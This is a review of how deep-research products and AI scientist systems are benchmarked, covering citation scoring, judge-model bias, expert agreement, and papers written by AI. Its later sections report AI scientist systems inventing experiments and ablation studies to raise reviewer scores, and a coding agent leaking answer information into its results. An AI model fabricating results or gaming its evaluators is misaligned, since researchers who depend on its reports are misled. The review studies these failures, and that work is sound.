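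DeepTRACE found no support in the listed sources for 97.5% of the relevant statements in Perplexity's reports. This result looks doubtful because it is hard to reconcile with a citation accuracy above 50%, unless most of the accurate citations belonged to statements that the judge had classed as irrelevant.

Citations are also harder to score when a program cannot open the cited page. About 15% of the addresses in the DeepTRACE study failed to load, often because of a paywall, and the team excluded them. Other testers count an inaccessible link as an error, so a report that relies on subscription journals could lose marks for citing good sources. *ScholarGym* (2026) cites earlier work in which evaluation failures often came from blocked pages and timeouts rather than the model's mistakes.

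A report with a perfect citation score can still contain false statements. The judge checks each statement against the cited page, which may be wrong or out of date. If a report takes a company's headcount of 4,000 from a 2023 article and presents it as current, the citation passes even if the company has since halved in size.

True statements can also make a misleading report if the system leaves out the other side. Venkit and colleagues found that OpenAI's product gave a one-sided answer to 54.7% of the debate questions, and the other deep-research products did worse. *DRBench Pro* (2026) evaluates support for claims separately from missing information. *DEER*, another benchmark for expert reports, warns that judges may miss errors that only a specialist would notice.

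### Questions whose answers change

A fixed answer or reference goes out of date when the question concerns current events or prices. *LiveResearchBench* (Wang, Ming and colleagues, 2025) contains 100 tasks written with this problem in mind. One task is to report on how artistic styles have evolved up to the present, with the tester filling in the date of the test. Another is to find the size of the US market for enterprise AI services.

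Each task has a checklist that GPT-5 drafted and human experts reviewed. For the market question, one item is whether the report gives the market size for 2024 and 2025, and another is whether it focuses on the United States. The checklist doesn't contain the figures themselves, so it remains usable when they change, but a report with the wrong figure can pass.

Other measures have to catch such errors. Besides coverage, which is the share of checklist items a report meets, there are five:

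- Presentation uses a list of ten yes-or-no items that is the same for every task.
- Consistency starts at 100 and falls with each contradiction in the report.
- Citation association starts at 100 and falls with each factual claim that lacks a proper citation. It is therefore closer to recall than to precision.
- Citation accuracy counts invalid links, irrelevant pages and unsupported claims.
- Depth of analysis comes from a direct comparison with a report by LangChain's Open Deep Research.

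The overall average covers only four of the six measures. These are some of the 2025 results:

| System | Presentation | Consistency | Coverage | Citation association | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Deep Research (with GPT-5) | 81.0 | 71.3 | 65.3 | 77.2 | 73.7 |
| GPT-5 with web search | 71.6 | 68.3 | 83.4 | 69.0 | 73.1 |
| Grok-4 Heavy | 75.9 | 59.4 | 89.3 | 64.7 | 72.3 |
| Perplexity Sonar Deep Research | 83.5 | 67.4 | 65.5 | 52.1 | 67.1 |
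| Gemini Deep Research | 62.1 | 63.0 | 75.8 | 64.6 | 66.4 |
| OpenAI o3 Deep Research | 71.3 | 64.2 | 85.0 | 30.9 | 62.9 |

Open Deep Research, a free system, has the highest average score, almost eleven points above OpenAI's system, but this ranking depends on weighting the four measures equally. OpenAI's system leads by about twenty points on coverage, and its average is low mainly because it left so many claims uncited. Gemini scored higher than Open Deep Research on depth, which the average doesn't include.

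The citation results show why it helps to measure both precision and recall. Open Deep Research did well on citation association, which means it usually attached a source to its claims. But its market-analysis reports averaged 68 cases each where the judge found that the cited page did not support the claim. Because this is a count rather than a rate, it penalises reports with many citations, but 68 is still a lot for a reader to find.

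Tasks like these also make old scores hard to reuse. A system tested in December can find pages that did not exist when its rival was tested in June, so a fair comparison requires testing both at about the same time. The alternative is to give every system web pages from a stored snapshot. Epoch AI, a research organisation, explains that the firm FutureSearch does this in its benchmark, which has the confusingly similar name Deep Research Bench. A snapshot keeps conditions the same but doesn't test how well a product finds current news.

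### How a complete but hard-to-read report would score

Suppose a system writes a 60-page report on the suburban charging stations. It covers every important topic and cites its sources well, but the sections are in no clear order and the recommendation doesn't appear until page 41. The table uses invented marks to compare this report with a clearly written version that has the same content and citations.

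| Method | Hard to read | Clearly written |
|---|---|---|
| DeepResearch Bench (RACE) | 51.5 | 53.3 |
| DeepResearch Bench II | 57% | 63% |
| ResearchRubrics | 77% | 85% |
| FACT citation accuracy | 85% | 85% |
| LiveResearchBench coverage | 100% | 100% |
| LiveResearchBench presentation | 90% | 100% |

Under RACE, the report scores 9.5 for comprehensiveness, 8 for insight, 8.5 for instruction following and 4 for readability. With the sample weights, its average is 7.95, which is higher than the reference report's 7.5. Doubling the readability score to 8 would add less than two points to the final score, because readability has a weight of 0.15.

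On DeepResearch Bench II, the report meets 40 of 70 criteria and fails four presentation criteria that the clear version meets. Its many facts affect the total far more than its presentation does. The ResearchRubrics score depends on which criteria the rubric's author included. In this example, the positive weights add up to 60, and the report earns 48 points but loses 2 for wordiness. The clear version avoids that penalty and earns 3 more points for good organisation. Without criteria for clarity or length, the two versions would score the same.

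The citation check doesn't measure readability. The report has 102 supported citations out of 120, far more effective citations than a concise report could have, so the check makes its length look like a strength.

LiveResearchBench reports presentation separately, but this score can still miss the problem because only one of its ten items covers whether the report has a clear, easy-to-follow structure. Six concern citations and the reference list, such as whether the numbering skips a number. A muddled report with tidy references can therefore score 90%, even if the recommendation doesn't appear until after page 40.

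## Do the scores agree with what experts think of the reports?

A scoring method can be consistent and still give high scores to reports that an expert would find poor. Researchers check for this with a meta-evaluation, a study of whether an evaluation method measures what it should. Usually people read two reports on the same question and say which they prefer, and the researchers count how often the preferred report also has the better score.

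Scores can match experts' opinions of whole systems or of single reports. Suppose experts compare systems A and B on 100 questions and prefer A's report on 60. A judge also prefers A's report on 60, but its choices are unrelated to the experts'. The judge and the experts will agree on only about 52 questions, yet both will rate A as the better system. A developer who claims to beat a product needs agreement about systems, but a reader who wants to know whether a particular report is good needs agreement about single reports, which is harder to achieve.

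### Five experts and six systems

In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026) measured both scores and expert opinions of reports for ScholarQA-CS2, a benchmark of computer-science questions from their own employer, the Allen Institute for AI. The benchmark's score averages four measures: how many of the necessary points a report covers, how many of its paragraphs are relevant, citation precision and citation recall.

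The team hired five expert annotators, four with doctorates and one with a master's degree. Each task presented a question and reports from three of six systems: OpenAI's deep-research product, Perplexity, Elicit, Storm and two versions of the institute's own ScholarQA. The annotators awarded the reports gold, silver and bronze medals according to their own preferences, with ties allowed. Each task took 45 to 50 minutes. The 200 questions produced 600 pairs of reports, and two annotators judged each pair.

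The two experts agreed on 55.0% of the pairs. In many of the others, one expert saw a tie and the other picked a winner. Hwang and colleagues say agreement rises to 82.9% if these pairs earn half credit, but half credit for all of the remaining 45% would bring the total to only 77.5%, so they must have used a more generous rule. The benchmark's scores matched the experts' preferences on 51.6% of pairs, and on 62.4% of those where the experts agreed. The scores therefore matched the experts' preferences almost as often as the experts agreed with each other, though that was only a little over half the time.

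The team compared rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. Tau was 0.40 for systems and 0.25 for single reports. Where the experts agreed with each other, it was 0.60 for systems and 0.36 for single reports.

Elicit accounts for much of the mismatch, as it ranked second on the benchmark but fifth with the experts. Without it, the correlation for systems rises to 0.70, and to 1.00 where the experts agreed. There is a case for leaving it out, because Hwang and colleagues had converted all the reports to one format, which may have harmed Elicit's presentation. But they excluded Elicit after seeing the results, and a perfect correlation among five systems means only that ten pairs are in the right order.

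The figures also depend heavily on which systems are in the comparison:

| Systems compared | Experts with each other | Scores with experts |
|---|---|---|
| The two most different in quality | 73.1% | 83.7% |
| Three of clearly different quality | 64.1% | 71.4% |
| All six | 55.0% | 51.6% |
| The three best | 57.0% | 44.6% |
| The two best | 55.3% | 43.4% |

A benchmark can pass its validation by telling good systems from bad ones and still be unreliable when two systems score nearly the same. This matters because developers often claim to have narrowly beaten a strong product. When Du and colleagues validated DeepResearch Bench on four systems, its scores agreed with experts on 71.3% of pairs, and the experts agreed with each other on 68.4%. Those figures are little evidence that the benchmark can correctly rank two systems half a point apart.

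Experts' overall preferences were a poor check on the separate measures. In a smaller round with 60 pairs of reports, the coverage measure matched the experts' preference only 25.0% of the time. When the same experts rated coverage itself, agreement rose to 58.3%. Hwang and colleagues therefore recommend using overall preferences only to validate a ranking of systems. To validate a measure of a particular quality, they recommend asking experts about that quality separately.

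### What expertise changes

In that smaller round, four of the experts had picked benchmark questions close to their own fields, and the scores agreed with the experts' overall preferences on 65.0% of pairs. In another round, all five experts wrote questions about their current or past research, and agreement was 57.3%. Hwang and colleagues conclude that the judge resembles a general researcher more than a specialist. That is plausible, but the second round had only 75 pairs, so the gap of about eight points could easily be chance. The second round also used different questions and replaced Elicit with another system, which could have affected agreement.

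Their follow-up is more persuasive. The team showed the experts 151 passages where the judge's relevance verdict differed from theirs, with the judge's reasons where available. Specialists and experts further from the topic kept their own verdict about equally often, 15–17% of the time. In the remaining cases, the experts further from the topic more often switched to the judge's answer, while the specialists more often called the difference subjective.

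Experts also wanted different things from a report. One annotator's rankings followed coverage and relevance most closely, while another gave much more weight to whether claims had proper citations. Averaging their votes may produce a ranking that suits neither. Annotators should resemble the intended users: specialists if the benchmark is supposed to measure specialist quality, and people with general knowledge of the field otherwise.

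Hwang and colleagues also had 15 AI researchers check 80 claims against their citations. For 69% of the claims, the researchers agreed with the judge about whether the sources fully supported the claim. In 85% of the disagreements, the judge had accepted a claim that the researcher rejected. Published citation scores may therefore be too high, although this would not change a ranking if the judge is equally lenient towards every system.

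### More favourable findings

Other teams have found much closer agreement. *DRBench Pro* measures how much of a tree of facts from Wikipedia a report covers, with separate scores for breadth and depth. Six agents each wrote reports on 12 tasks, and three experts rated the 72 reports from 1 to 10. For each task, the team ranked the six reports once by score and once by the experts' average rating. The average Spearman correlation, another measure of how well two rankings match, was 0.78 for breadth, 0.81 for depth and 0.83 for overall quality.

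Differences in design help reconcile the two studies' results. DRBench Pro compared its scores with the average of three experts' ratings, which smooths out personal taste, whereas Hwang and colleagues compared the scores with individual experts. The DRBench Pro experts also directly rated breadth and depth, the qualities its scores target. And if some of the six agents were clearly weaker than others, they would have been easier to rank.

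Luan, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *FinResearchBench II*, measured agreement on single criteria. Three financial analysts with about ten years' experience each and three judge models (GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro) answered yes-or-no questions about financial reports. Across 4,052 questions, a judge model and an analyst gave the same answer 84.8% of the time on average, compared with 81.1% for two analysts.

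A judge can agree with experts more than they agree with each other if the experts make different mistakes. Two analysts who are each right 90% of the time will agree on 82% of questions if their errors are unrelated. A judge that is right 95% of the time will agree with each of them on 86%. This pattern does not prove that the judge is more accurate, because it would also appear if the judge simply followed the most common opinion, right or wrong.

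The paper's figure of 98.67% agreement between the analysts and the judges covers only the 2,867 questions on which all three analysts were unanimous and all three judges were too. The finished benchmark keeps a criterion only if the judges were unanimous on all ten reports and the criterion separated at least one report from the others, which left 2,600 of 14,450 criteria. This makes the scores repeatable, but it probably discards many of the questions that call for an expert's judgement. Agreement on yes-or-no checks also doesn't show that the analysts would rank whole reports in the same order as the scores do.

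### Approving a score and giving one

Shi, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *A Tale of Two Graphs*, present DualGraph, a research agent that scored 53.08 on DeepResearch Bench, against 52.54 for Gemini's product. To show that such scores are reliable, they took five reports from DualGraph and five from OpenAI's product, with 254 criteria in total. Five annotators read each report and the reference report, then rated each of the judge's marks, with its reasoning, as "reasonable" or "unreasonable". They rated 97.5% of the marks as reasonable.

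Asking annotators whether they accept the judge's marks is a weaker test than asking them to mark the reports before they see those marks, because many marks can be reasonable for the same passage. An annotator who accepts a 7 for OpenAI and an 8 for DualGraph might have accepted the reverse just as readily. That would change the winner on a benchmark where half a point separates the leaders. The audit could catch absurd marks, but it could not confirm DualGraph's lead.

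A plausible explanation can also sway the person checking it. In *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026), experts first judged factual claims on their own and then saw an AI agent's verdict and reasons. On 23 claims, the expert was right at first and the agent was wrong, and the expert switched to the agent's verdict on four of them. On another 16 claims, both were wrong, and the experts corrected none of them after reading the agent's reasons. An approval test will not reveal a judge's mistake if the annotator would have made the same one.

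### Comparing two reports directly

A judge can also read two reports side by side and say which is better. *CompareDR* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) combines these comparisons with separate scoring. Its judge scores each report on its own for most questions of coverage and evidence. For reasoning, synthesis and readability, it compares reports in pairs and reads each pair in both orders.

A reviewer gave preferences on 80 pairs of reports without knowing which system had written each one. The combined method agreed with the reviewer on 69 pairs (86.25%), and GPT-5.5 agreed on 67 when simply asked to compare the two full reports. The scoring methods of the benchmarks that supplied the questions (DeepResearch Bench, its successor and ResearchRubrics) agreed on only 51. Direct comparison therefore predicted this reviewer's preferences much better than scoring each report separately.

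All 80 preferences came from one member of the project team, so we don't know how often a second reader would have agreed. This is a serious gap, given how much the experts in the Allen Institute study differed. The method also failed to identify as ties any of the seven pairs that the reviewer called a tie.

Several of the paper's contributors work at Meituan, whose LongCat system came second with 82.62 points, just behind ChatGPT's 83.08. The reviewer's 80 pairs don't confirm that close result because they came from a different batch of reports, in which LongCat scored 68.77 and OpenAI's product scored 84.12.

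### Length, style and family resemblance

Wu and colleagues cite earlier research showing that automated comparisons can favour longer answers. The evidence is weaker for research reports. Sharma and colleagues found a correlation between length and score, but it may come from useful extra content, and none of the agreement figures above separates the effect of length from that of content.

There is better evidence that fluent writing can hide bad reasoning. For *DREAM*, Ben Avraham, Li and colleagues (2026) prepared two fluent, well-structured reports on each of ten complex questions, one sound and one with planted flaws such as circular arguments. The flawed reports scored only about 9% lower on average under RACE, DeepResearch Bench's scoring procedure, and several scored higher than the sound versions.

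A judge might also favour systems built on models from its own family. Luan and colleagues tested this by removing one of their three judges at a time. Google's product stayed in third place without the Gemini judge. ChatGPT dropped one place without the GPT judge, but it had been almost tied with the next product. This is reassuring about their benchmark, but less so about others. Luan and colleagues keep only criteria on which the judges are unanimous, so one judge's favouritism would usually get a criterion thrown out, which can't happen in a benchmark with a single judge.

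A benchmark may also favour models related to the one that wrote it. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the questions and criteria for *DRBench Pro*, and Claude Opus 5 came first. When part of the benchmark was rebuilt with Kimi K2.6, a model from another company, Claude still led on ten sample tasks, but its lead over Grok 4.5 shrank from 5.6 points to 2.6. Ten tasks are too few to tell how much of that drop was due to bias in the original test.

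### Different grades for the same text

A language model acting as a judge can give the same report different scores on different runs. Luan and colleagues ran the same judge three times on identical material, and 9.0% of its yes-or-no verdicts changed at least once. Verdicts about insight changed most often (10.0%) and those about following instructions least often (6.9%). Random changes mostly cancel out over thousands of criteria, but they can determine which of two systems with nearly equal scores ranks higher.

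The order of presentation can cause a more systematic error. Wu and colleagues swapped the two reports in each pair and counted how often the judge picked a different winner. GPT-5.5 did so in 6.3% of cases, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in 13.0% and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 15.3%. In a smaller trial, Gemini's choice on readability changed 20 times, and each time it had picked the report shown first in both orders. Repeating the comparison in the same order would not reveal this bias, so testers need to run both orders and average the results.

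### The new judge on DeepResearch Bench

GPT-5.5 replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro as the official RACE judge in May 2026. RACE scores a report relative to a reference report, so a judge that was equally stricter on both would hardly change the score. For example, if the report's mark fell from 8.0 to 7.6 and the reference's from 7.5 to 7.1, the score would go from 51.6 to 51.7. The switch matters if the two judges disagree about which report is better.

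The choice of judge model sometimes changes the ranking. Wu and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.5 apply the CompareDR method to the same 80 reports from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meituan. Gemini ranked Meituan's LongCat above OpenAI's and Anthropic's products, while GPT-5.5 ranked it below them. Google's product held the same place under both judges, so using a Google model as judge did not raise its rank. DeepSeek's model gave the same order as GPT-5.5. In the Allen Institute study, by contrast, the choice of judge made little difference. Six configurations of models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed with the experts on 51.5% to 57.1% of pairs.

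The evidence for DeepResearch Bench itself is indirect. Shi and colleagues took the products' reports from the benchmark's collection and rescored them all with one judge, which may not have been GPT-5.5. Gemini's product scored 52.54, OpenAI's 46.68 and Perplexity's 42.44. Gemini led OpenAI by 5.9 points, up from 1.9 under the original judge in April 2025. The lead may have grown because the judge changed, or because the collection held newer Gemini reports. Having both judges score the same stored reports under RACE would show whether the judge made the difference. Without that test, scores from before and after May 2026 do not belong in the same ranking.

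Using a newer judge also doesn't make RACE sensitive to small improvements. Wu and colleagues edited 40 reports to produce 40 better versions, 40 worse and 40 of equal quality, and people confirmed the direction of each change. With GPT-5.5 as the judge, RACE classified 41.2% of the edits correctly, compared with about a third for guessing. CompareDR's combined method, with a DeepSeek judge, classified 64.7% correctly. Both figures are somewhat inflated because the team set each method's threshold for "equal" using the same edits.

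### Judges that look things up

A judge without web access can't tell whether a report is out of date unless its training data or instructions contain the current facts. Ben Avraham and colleagues, most of whom work at Amazon Web Services, argue that a judge needs the same abilities as the system it grades. In their method, DREAM, an agent first researches the question, then writes a checklist of current facts that a good report should contain, questions that test the report's reasoning, and a plan for checking each answer. A language model then applies the checklist, and an agent with search tools carries out the plans. Separately, DREAM searches the web for evidence on the report's factual claims, whether or not they have citations.

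For a question about TikTok's legal status in the United States, one DeepResearch Bench criterion is whether the report identifies the relevant law, which an old report can do. DREAM's checklist includes whether the report gives the current deadline, 23 January 2026.

The team tested this on 20 such questions, comparing reports written from current information in December 2025 with reports that simulated knowledge ending in January 2025 and January 2024. DREAM's score for key information fell from 79.4 to 44.8 and then 22.3. RACE's score for comprehensiveness was 50.02 for the current reports and 50.04 for those almost a year out of date. In another test, the team replaced true claims with false ones and gave each false claim a citation that supported it. DeepResearch Bench's citation score did not change, while DREAM's factuality score fell as the share of false claims rose.

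These experiments show that DREAM detects defects that other methods miss, but the team created the defects and used small samples, so the results don't show that it ranks real products as experts would. The team checked DREAM's writing-quality scores against RACE's instead of asking people. DREAM also costs more to run and depends on search results that may be wrong.

Checking facts may not bring a judge closer to readers' preferences either. CompareDR includes a step that verifies important claims against outside sources, but removing its findings from the scoring didn't change agreement, which stayed at 69 of 80 pairs. Agreement was also lower on evidence (58.75%) than on any other quality. A reader who compares two long reports without checking their sources can easily prefer the one with more errors, so a judge that caught those errors would seem to agree with people less.

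### When the experts are wrong

Huang and colleagues tested how well experts can check facts. They gave PhD-level specialists claims from AI-written reports in their own fields. A quarter of the claims were hidden tests whose answers the team already knew, and most of these contained a planted error, such as reversed cause and effect or a conclusion that went beyond the evidence. The experts knew that there were hidden tests and that their full pay depended on passing them. Working alone, they judged only 60.8% of the test claims correctly.

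The team then had an AI agent check each claim and submit evidence whenever it disagreed with the expert's verdict. The expert decided which case was stronger. After three rounds with increasingly capable agents, accuracy on the hidden claims reached 90.9%. Reviewing the claims a second time could explain some of that rise, but in the first round the experts never corrected a mistake that the agent had also made, which suggests that most of the rise came from the agent's evidence.

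When a judge and an expert disagree about a fact, the expert may be wrong, so a benchmark that scores judges against a single round of expert labels may count some correct verdicts as errors. Auditing the labels helps when the question is clear and evidence can settle it, but it wouldn't resolve a disagreement between two experts about which report is more insightful.

### Preference arenas

An arena replaces a handful of experts with many voters. Users of Search Arena see two anonymous answers and choose the better one, and the site converts the votes into Elo ratings, as used in chess. In *DR-Arena*, Gao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tried to reproduce the site's ranking without human voters. Their program builds questions from current web pages and has Gemini 3 Pro judge pairs of answers. If neither system wins clearly, the program asks harder questions aimed at the weaker system's failures.

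The resulting ranking of six models with web search had a Spearman correlation of 0.94 with Search Arena's. The team calculated correlations of 0.76 for BrowseComp (five models), 0.40 for DeepResearch Bench (four models) and −0.63 for LiveResearchBench (four models). With so few models, these figures can change a lot if one or two models change places.

The human ranking also barely separates some of the models. Second and fifth place in Search Arena were 12 Elo points apart, so the higher-rated model would win about 52% of their contests, and reproducing that order exactly is partly luck. The ranking also covers chat models with search, which write shorter answers than a deep-research product.

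DR-Arena's ranking differed from the voters' on one pair, Claude Opus 4.1 and Perplexity's Sonar Pro. Gao and colleagues think that voters liked Claude's writing and overlooked invented figures that the automated judge had penalised. If so, matching the voters more closely would have made the automated ranking worse. SciArena, a similar platform for questions about scientific literature, collects preferences from experts. They may be better at spotting invented figures, but they can also disagree about what makes a good report.

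## How are systems that run experiments compared, and can they be compared with report writers?

Suppose a scientist wants to know how production conditions affect the efficiency of perovskite solar cells, which are made by coating and heating thin layers. A deep-research product would search for published studies and return a cited summary. For a similar question, Kosmos, an AI scientist system from Edison Scientific, ran its own statistical analyses of sensor readings from the coating and heating steps to find which conditions mattered most (Mitchener, Yiu et al., *Kosmos*, 2025). The summary would help a newcomer to the field, and the analysis would help the laboratory that took the readings. The two are hard to rank as research because one summarises existing knowledge and the other tries to add to it.

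AI scientist systems are also hard to compare with each other. In *XScientist*, Luo (2026) collects developers' published results and argues that they don't belong in a single ranking. An automated reviewer gave The AI Scientist an average mark of 3.82. The main result for its successor, AI Scientist-v2, is that a conference workshop accepted one of the three papers its developers selected for submission. In preliminary laboratory tests on leukaemia cells, three of five drugs proposed by Google's Co-Scientist reduced the cells' viability. The systems also differ in their models, tools, budgets and human help, and in whether their developers count failed runs.

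### Tasks that both kinds of system can attempt

**Literature synthesis** is the easiest place to compare the two kinds of system. Kosmos contains an agent that searches the literature, so a tester could give it and a deep-research product the same question and score both reports in the usual ways. The Allen Institute study similarly compared products from OpenAI and Perplexity with Elicit and ScholarQA, which specialise in scientific papers. But this kind of test leaves out everything an AI scientist system does after reading, so a system could score highest without being able to analyse a dataset.

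Both kinds of system can also **propose hypotheses**. Of the AI scientist systems, Co-Scientist is the closest to a report writer, because it generates hypotheses but does not run or analyse experiments. Experts could rate its proposals alongside those of a deep-research product without knowing which system produced each. Their ratings would show which ideas seem plausible, but most plausible ideas fail. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (Miyai, Toyooka and colleagues, 2025) reports that about ten ideas were needed for each one that worked. It also cites another system, DeepScientist, which produced about 5,000 ideas, only 21 of which led to real innovations.

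**Replication** tests have the advantage that the result is already known. In CORE-Bench, systems reproduce the results of 90 papers from the original code and data, and in PaperBench they replicate 20 machine-learning papers and are scored on 8,316 criteria. A deep-research product could compete only if it could run substantial amounts of code. Replication also doesn't test whether a system can choose a worthwhile research question. Some of these tests are already too easy. Princeton HAL now declares *CORE-Bench Hard* solved on the benchmark's page, after Claude Opus 4.5 did far better in a different harness and staff corrected some grading errors.

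**Laboratory outcomes** are the most convincing evidence because they don't depend on how well a system writes. *End-to-end autonomous scientific discovery on a real optical platform* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes Qiushi Engine, a system from Zhejiang University that is connected to real optical equipment. A deep-research product has no equipment, so people would have to test its suggestions. Such tests are slow and usually cover few candidates. Co-Scientist's test covered five compounds, which is too few to separate two good systems, and experts chose the five, so some of the credit belongs to them.

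### FARS against four other systems

Ravideshik and Kejriwal (2026), in *Can AI Evaluate AI Scientists?*, compared whole papers. They took 15 research proposals in machine learning and AI safety that FARS, a commercial AI scientist system, had generated and turned into papers. They then gave the same projects to two versions of Sakana's AI Scientist, CycleResearcher and Data-to-Paper. These four systems produced 60 new papers, bringing the total to 75 with those from FARS.

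Three language models reviewed every paper for originality, rigour, clarity and significance, and gave it an overall mark from 1 to 5. A fourth mark combined their reviews. These are the averages:

| System | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FARS | 2.14 | 2.47 | 2.47 | 2.27 |
| CycleResearcher | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Data-to-Paper | 1.87 | 1.07 | 1.00 | 1.07 |
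| AI Scientist (v1) | 1.87 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| AI Scientist-v2 | 1.67 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Ravideshik and Kejriwal give the range for the other systems as 1.00 to 1.87, but CycleResearcher's average from GPT-5.4 appears to be 2.0, so FARS was barely ahead in that reviewer's scores.

Gemini and Claude gave FARS marks more than twice as high as its rivals', but this ratio means little on a scale that starts at 1. Claude gave the lowest possible mark to all 60 rival papers, and Gemini gave it to 59, so their marks can't be used to rank the four rivals or measure how far each is behind FARS. FARS averaged below the middle of the scale. It scored highest on clarity, at 2.87 in the combined review, compared with 2.00 for each of the other three qualities.

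The set-up favoured FARS in several ways:

- FARS wrote the proposals, so they suited its way of working. Ravideshik and Kejriwal had to convert them for the other systems.
- They used only proposals for which FARS had released a dataset, because Data-to-Paper needs one. Data-to-Paper received the dataset instead of the proposal, so it may not have known what question the reviewers expected it to answer.
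- Each version of the AI Scientist wrote three papers per proposal, on different ideas. A language model then merged the three into one. The result could easily be less coherent than any of the originals, and reviewers might blame the AI Scientist for faults that the merging introduced.
- All four rivals ran on GPT-4o, a model from 2024. FARS had 160 graphics processors for its experiments, and the cost comparison leaves it out.

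The results are good evidence that two of the three reviewers preferred these FARS papers to those the other systems produced under these conditions, but they don't show that FARS has a better research method. A fairer test would use proposals from an outside source, run every system on the same base model, and review the AI Scientist's papers separately.

### Did the reviewers agree?

Ravideshik and Kejriwal cite the agreement between Gemini and Claude as evidence that the marks are reliable. The Spearman correlation between the two models' marks was 0.907 across the 75 papers. GPT-5.4's marks had a correlation of only about 0.32 with those of each of the other two models, which Ravideshik and Kejriwal attribute to its using different criteria.

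The high correlation mostly reflects the gap between FARS and everyone else, because both models gave nearly all the rival papers a 1 and nearly all the FARS papers something higher. When the correlation is recalculated from the published marks for the 15 FARS papers alone, it falls to about 0.17, so their scores show little agreement on which FARS papers were good. For example, Gemini gave one FARS paper a 4 and Claude gave it a 2, while another received a 1 from Gemini and a 3 from Claude.

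GPT-5.4 may not have used very different criteria either. It gave most papers a 2, whichever system had written them, so there was little variation to correlate with anything. The combined mark had a correlation of 0.961 with both Gemini's and Claude's marks, but it is a synthesis of the same reviews, so it is not independent confirmation of them.

### Experiments that never took place

The reviewers in the FARS study read only the finished papers. Miyai and colleagues, from the University of Tokyo, compared papers with the code and results behind them and found problems that a reader could not have seen from the papers alone.

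Jr. AI Scientist imitates a new research student. It receives a published paper with its code, looks for a weakness, tries to improve the method and writes up the result. Its developers ran it on three published papers, generated six new papers from each and chose the best-looking one from each set. DeepReviewer, a language model trained to review papers, gave the three chosen papers an average score of 5.75 out of 10. The next-best system, Zochi, averaged 4.50, and AI Scientist-v2 averaged 2.75.

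Choosing the best papers raised Jr. AI Scientist's score a little, since all 18 of its papers averaged 5.30. The comparison also covered only two papers by Zochi and three by AI Scientist-v2. A larger difference is that Jr. AI Scientist started from a successful human paper with working code, while AI Scientist-v2 started from a general idea. Jr. AI Scientist's lead may show that starting from an existing paper is an easier way to produce a good one, which was partly the team's point.

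The manual check is more informative than the scores. For one source paper, the team selected a version that had scored 6 over two that had scored 6.25 and 6.50. The team found more invented numbers and claims in the higher-scoring versions. Even the selected papers had serious faults, including irrelevant citations and conclusions that the figures did not support. At least two of the three described additional experiments that had never taken place, despite an explicit instruction not to.

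The team also found that AI reviews could encourage fabrication. When an AI reviewer criticised a draft for having too few ablation studies, which remove one part of a method to measure how much it contributes, the writing agent often made some up, and the paper's score rose. A reviewer that sees only the text cannot detect this. Giving the writing agent fuller, better organised records of the real experiments reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

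Real experiments can also give misleading results. One task was to distinguish familiar kinds of image from unfamiliar ones, and the coding agent often adjusted each image's score using the other images in its batch. Each test batch contained only one of the two types, so the adjustment leaked information about the answer and inflated the results. Someone who knew the field could spot the error in the code, but a paper on such a method would have reported only the better score. The team kept these methods out of the three papers it released.

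These faults have no exact equivalent in a deep-research report. A reader can open a cited page and see whether it supports a claim, but checking an experimental claim requires the code, data and logs. Evaluators who read both kinds of document in the same way will therefore be more lenient towards the system that claims to have run experiments.

### AI papers against accepted papers

*ScientistTwo* (Nam, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), from Google Cloud AI Research, compares its system with a more ambitious baseline, papers accepted at leading machine-learning conferences. The system was given the problems and code from 107 such papers and asked to find a better method for each. It succeeded on 86. The average improvement was 25.2%, but the median was 7.7%, so a few large gains raised the average.

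Two automated reviewers then judged the new papers and the human originals. The counts below follow from the percentages that Nam and colleagues published.

| Papers | Number | ScholarPeer would accept | Stanford Agentic Reviewer would accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human originals | 107 | 79 (74%) | 94 (88%) |
| ScientistTwo, completed papers | 86 | 79 (92%) | 62 (72%) |
| ScientistTwo, counting the 21 failures as rejections | 107 | 79 (74%) | 62 (58%) |

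ScientistTwo does much better with ScholarPeer, but that result is weaker evidence because the system uses ScholarPeer's reviews to improve its drafts until they score well. Nam and colleagues acknowledge this and treat the Stanford reviewer, which was not used in development, as the independent test. On that test, human papers did better overall. ScientistTwo's papers had slightly higher average ratings than the originals from NeurIPS 2025 (5.6 against 5.5) and ICLR 2026 (5.4 against 5.2), but lower ratings than the ICML 2026 papers, all of which the conference had selected as spotlights (5.7 against 6.1).

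In one experiment, the system revised the 49 papers based on ICML problems in response to ScholarPeer's criticism. After one round of criticism and extra experiments, the number the Stanford reviewer would accept rose from 24 to 36. A second round raised ScholarPeer's acceptances from 39 to 46, but the Stanford reviewer's fell from 36 to 34, though a change of two papers could be chance. The first round seems to have improved the papers by both reviewers' standards, while the second raised acceptances only from ScholarPeer, whose advice the system was following.

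Whether to count the 21 failures is debatable. A user who pays about $3,800 for each run cares how often runs work. But the human papers are also a selection of successes, because nobody counted the abandoned projects. The starting points also differ, since the human researchers had to develop the original method and ScientistTwo could begin with it.

Nam and colleagues also asked nine experienced researchers to compare 33 of the new papers with human-written ones. On a scale where 3 means equal, the new papers averaged 3.0 overall, 2.9 for the method and 3.5 for the choice of baselines and benchmarks. This is better evidence of parity than the automated reviews.

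The team partly addressed the problem that Miyai and colleagues found. An audit reran the code for 49 papers and reproduced all the reported scores. It also compared each paper's description of its method with the code. Eleven of the 49 descriptions did not match before a correction step, and all of them matched afterwards. ScientistTwo corrects its papers using the same kinds of check as the audit, so a clean result is partly to be expected. But reproducing a score by running the code is much stronger evidence than a favourable review of the text.

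### Checking a system's findings

Mitchener and colleagues tested Kosmos by checking whether its statements were true. In a run of up to 12 hours, the system reads about 1,500 papers and executes about 42,000 lines of code on average. It then writes three or four reports, citing a paper or a piece of analysis for each statement.

The team took 102 statements from three Kosmos reports it considered representative. Expert scientists tried to confirm each statement with their own analysis or literature search. They did not see the code or papers Kosmos had cited, so they were not just approving its reasoning. They judged 81 of the statements (79.4%) accurate.

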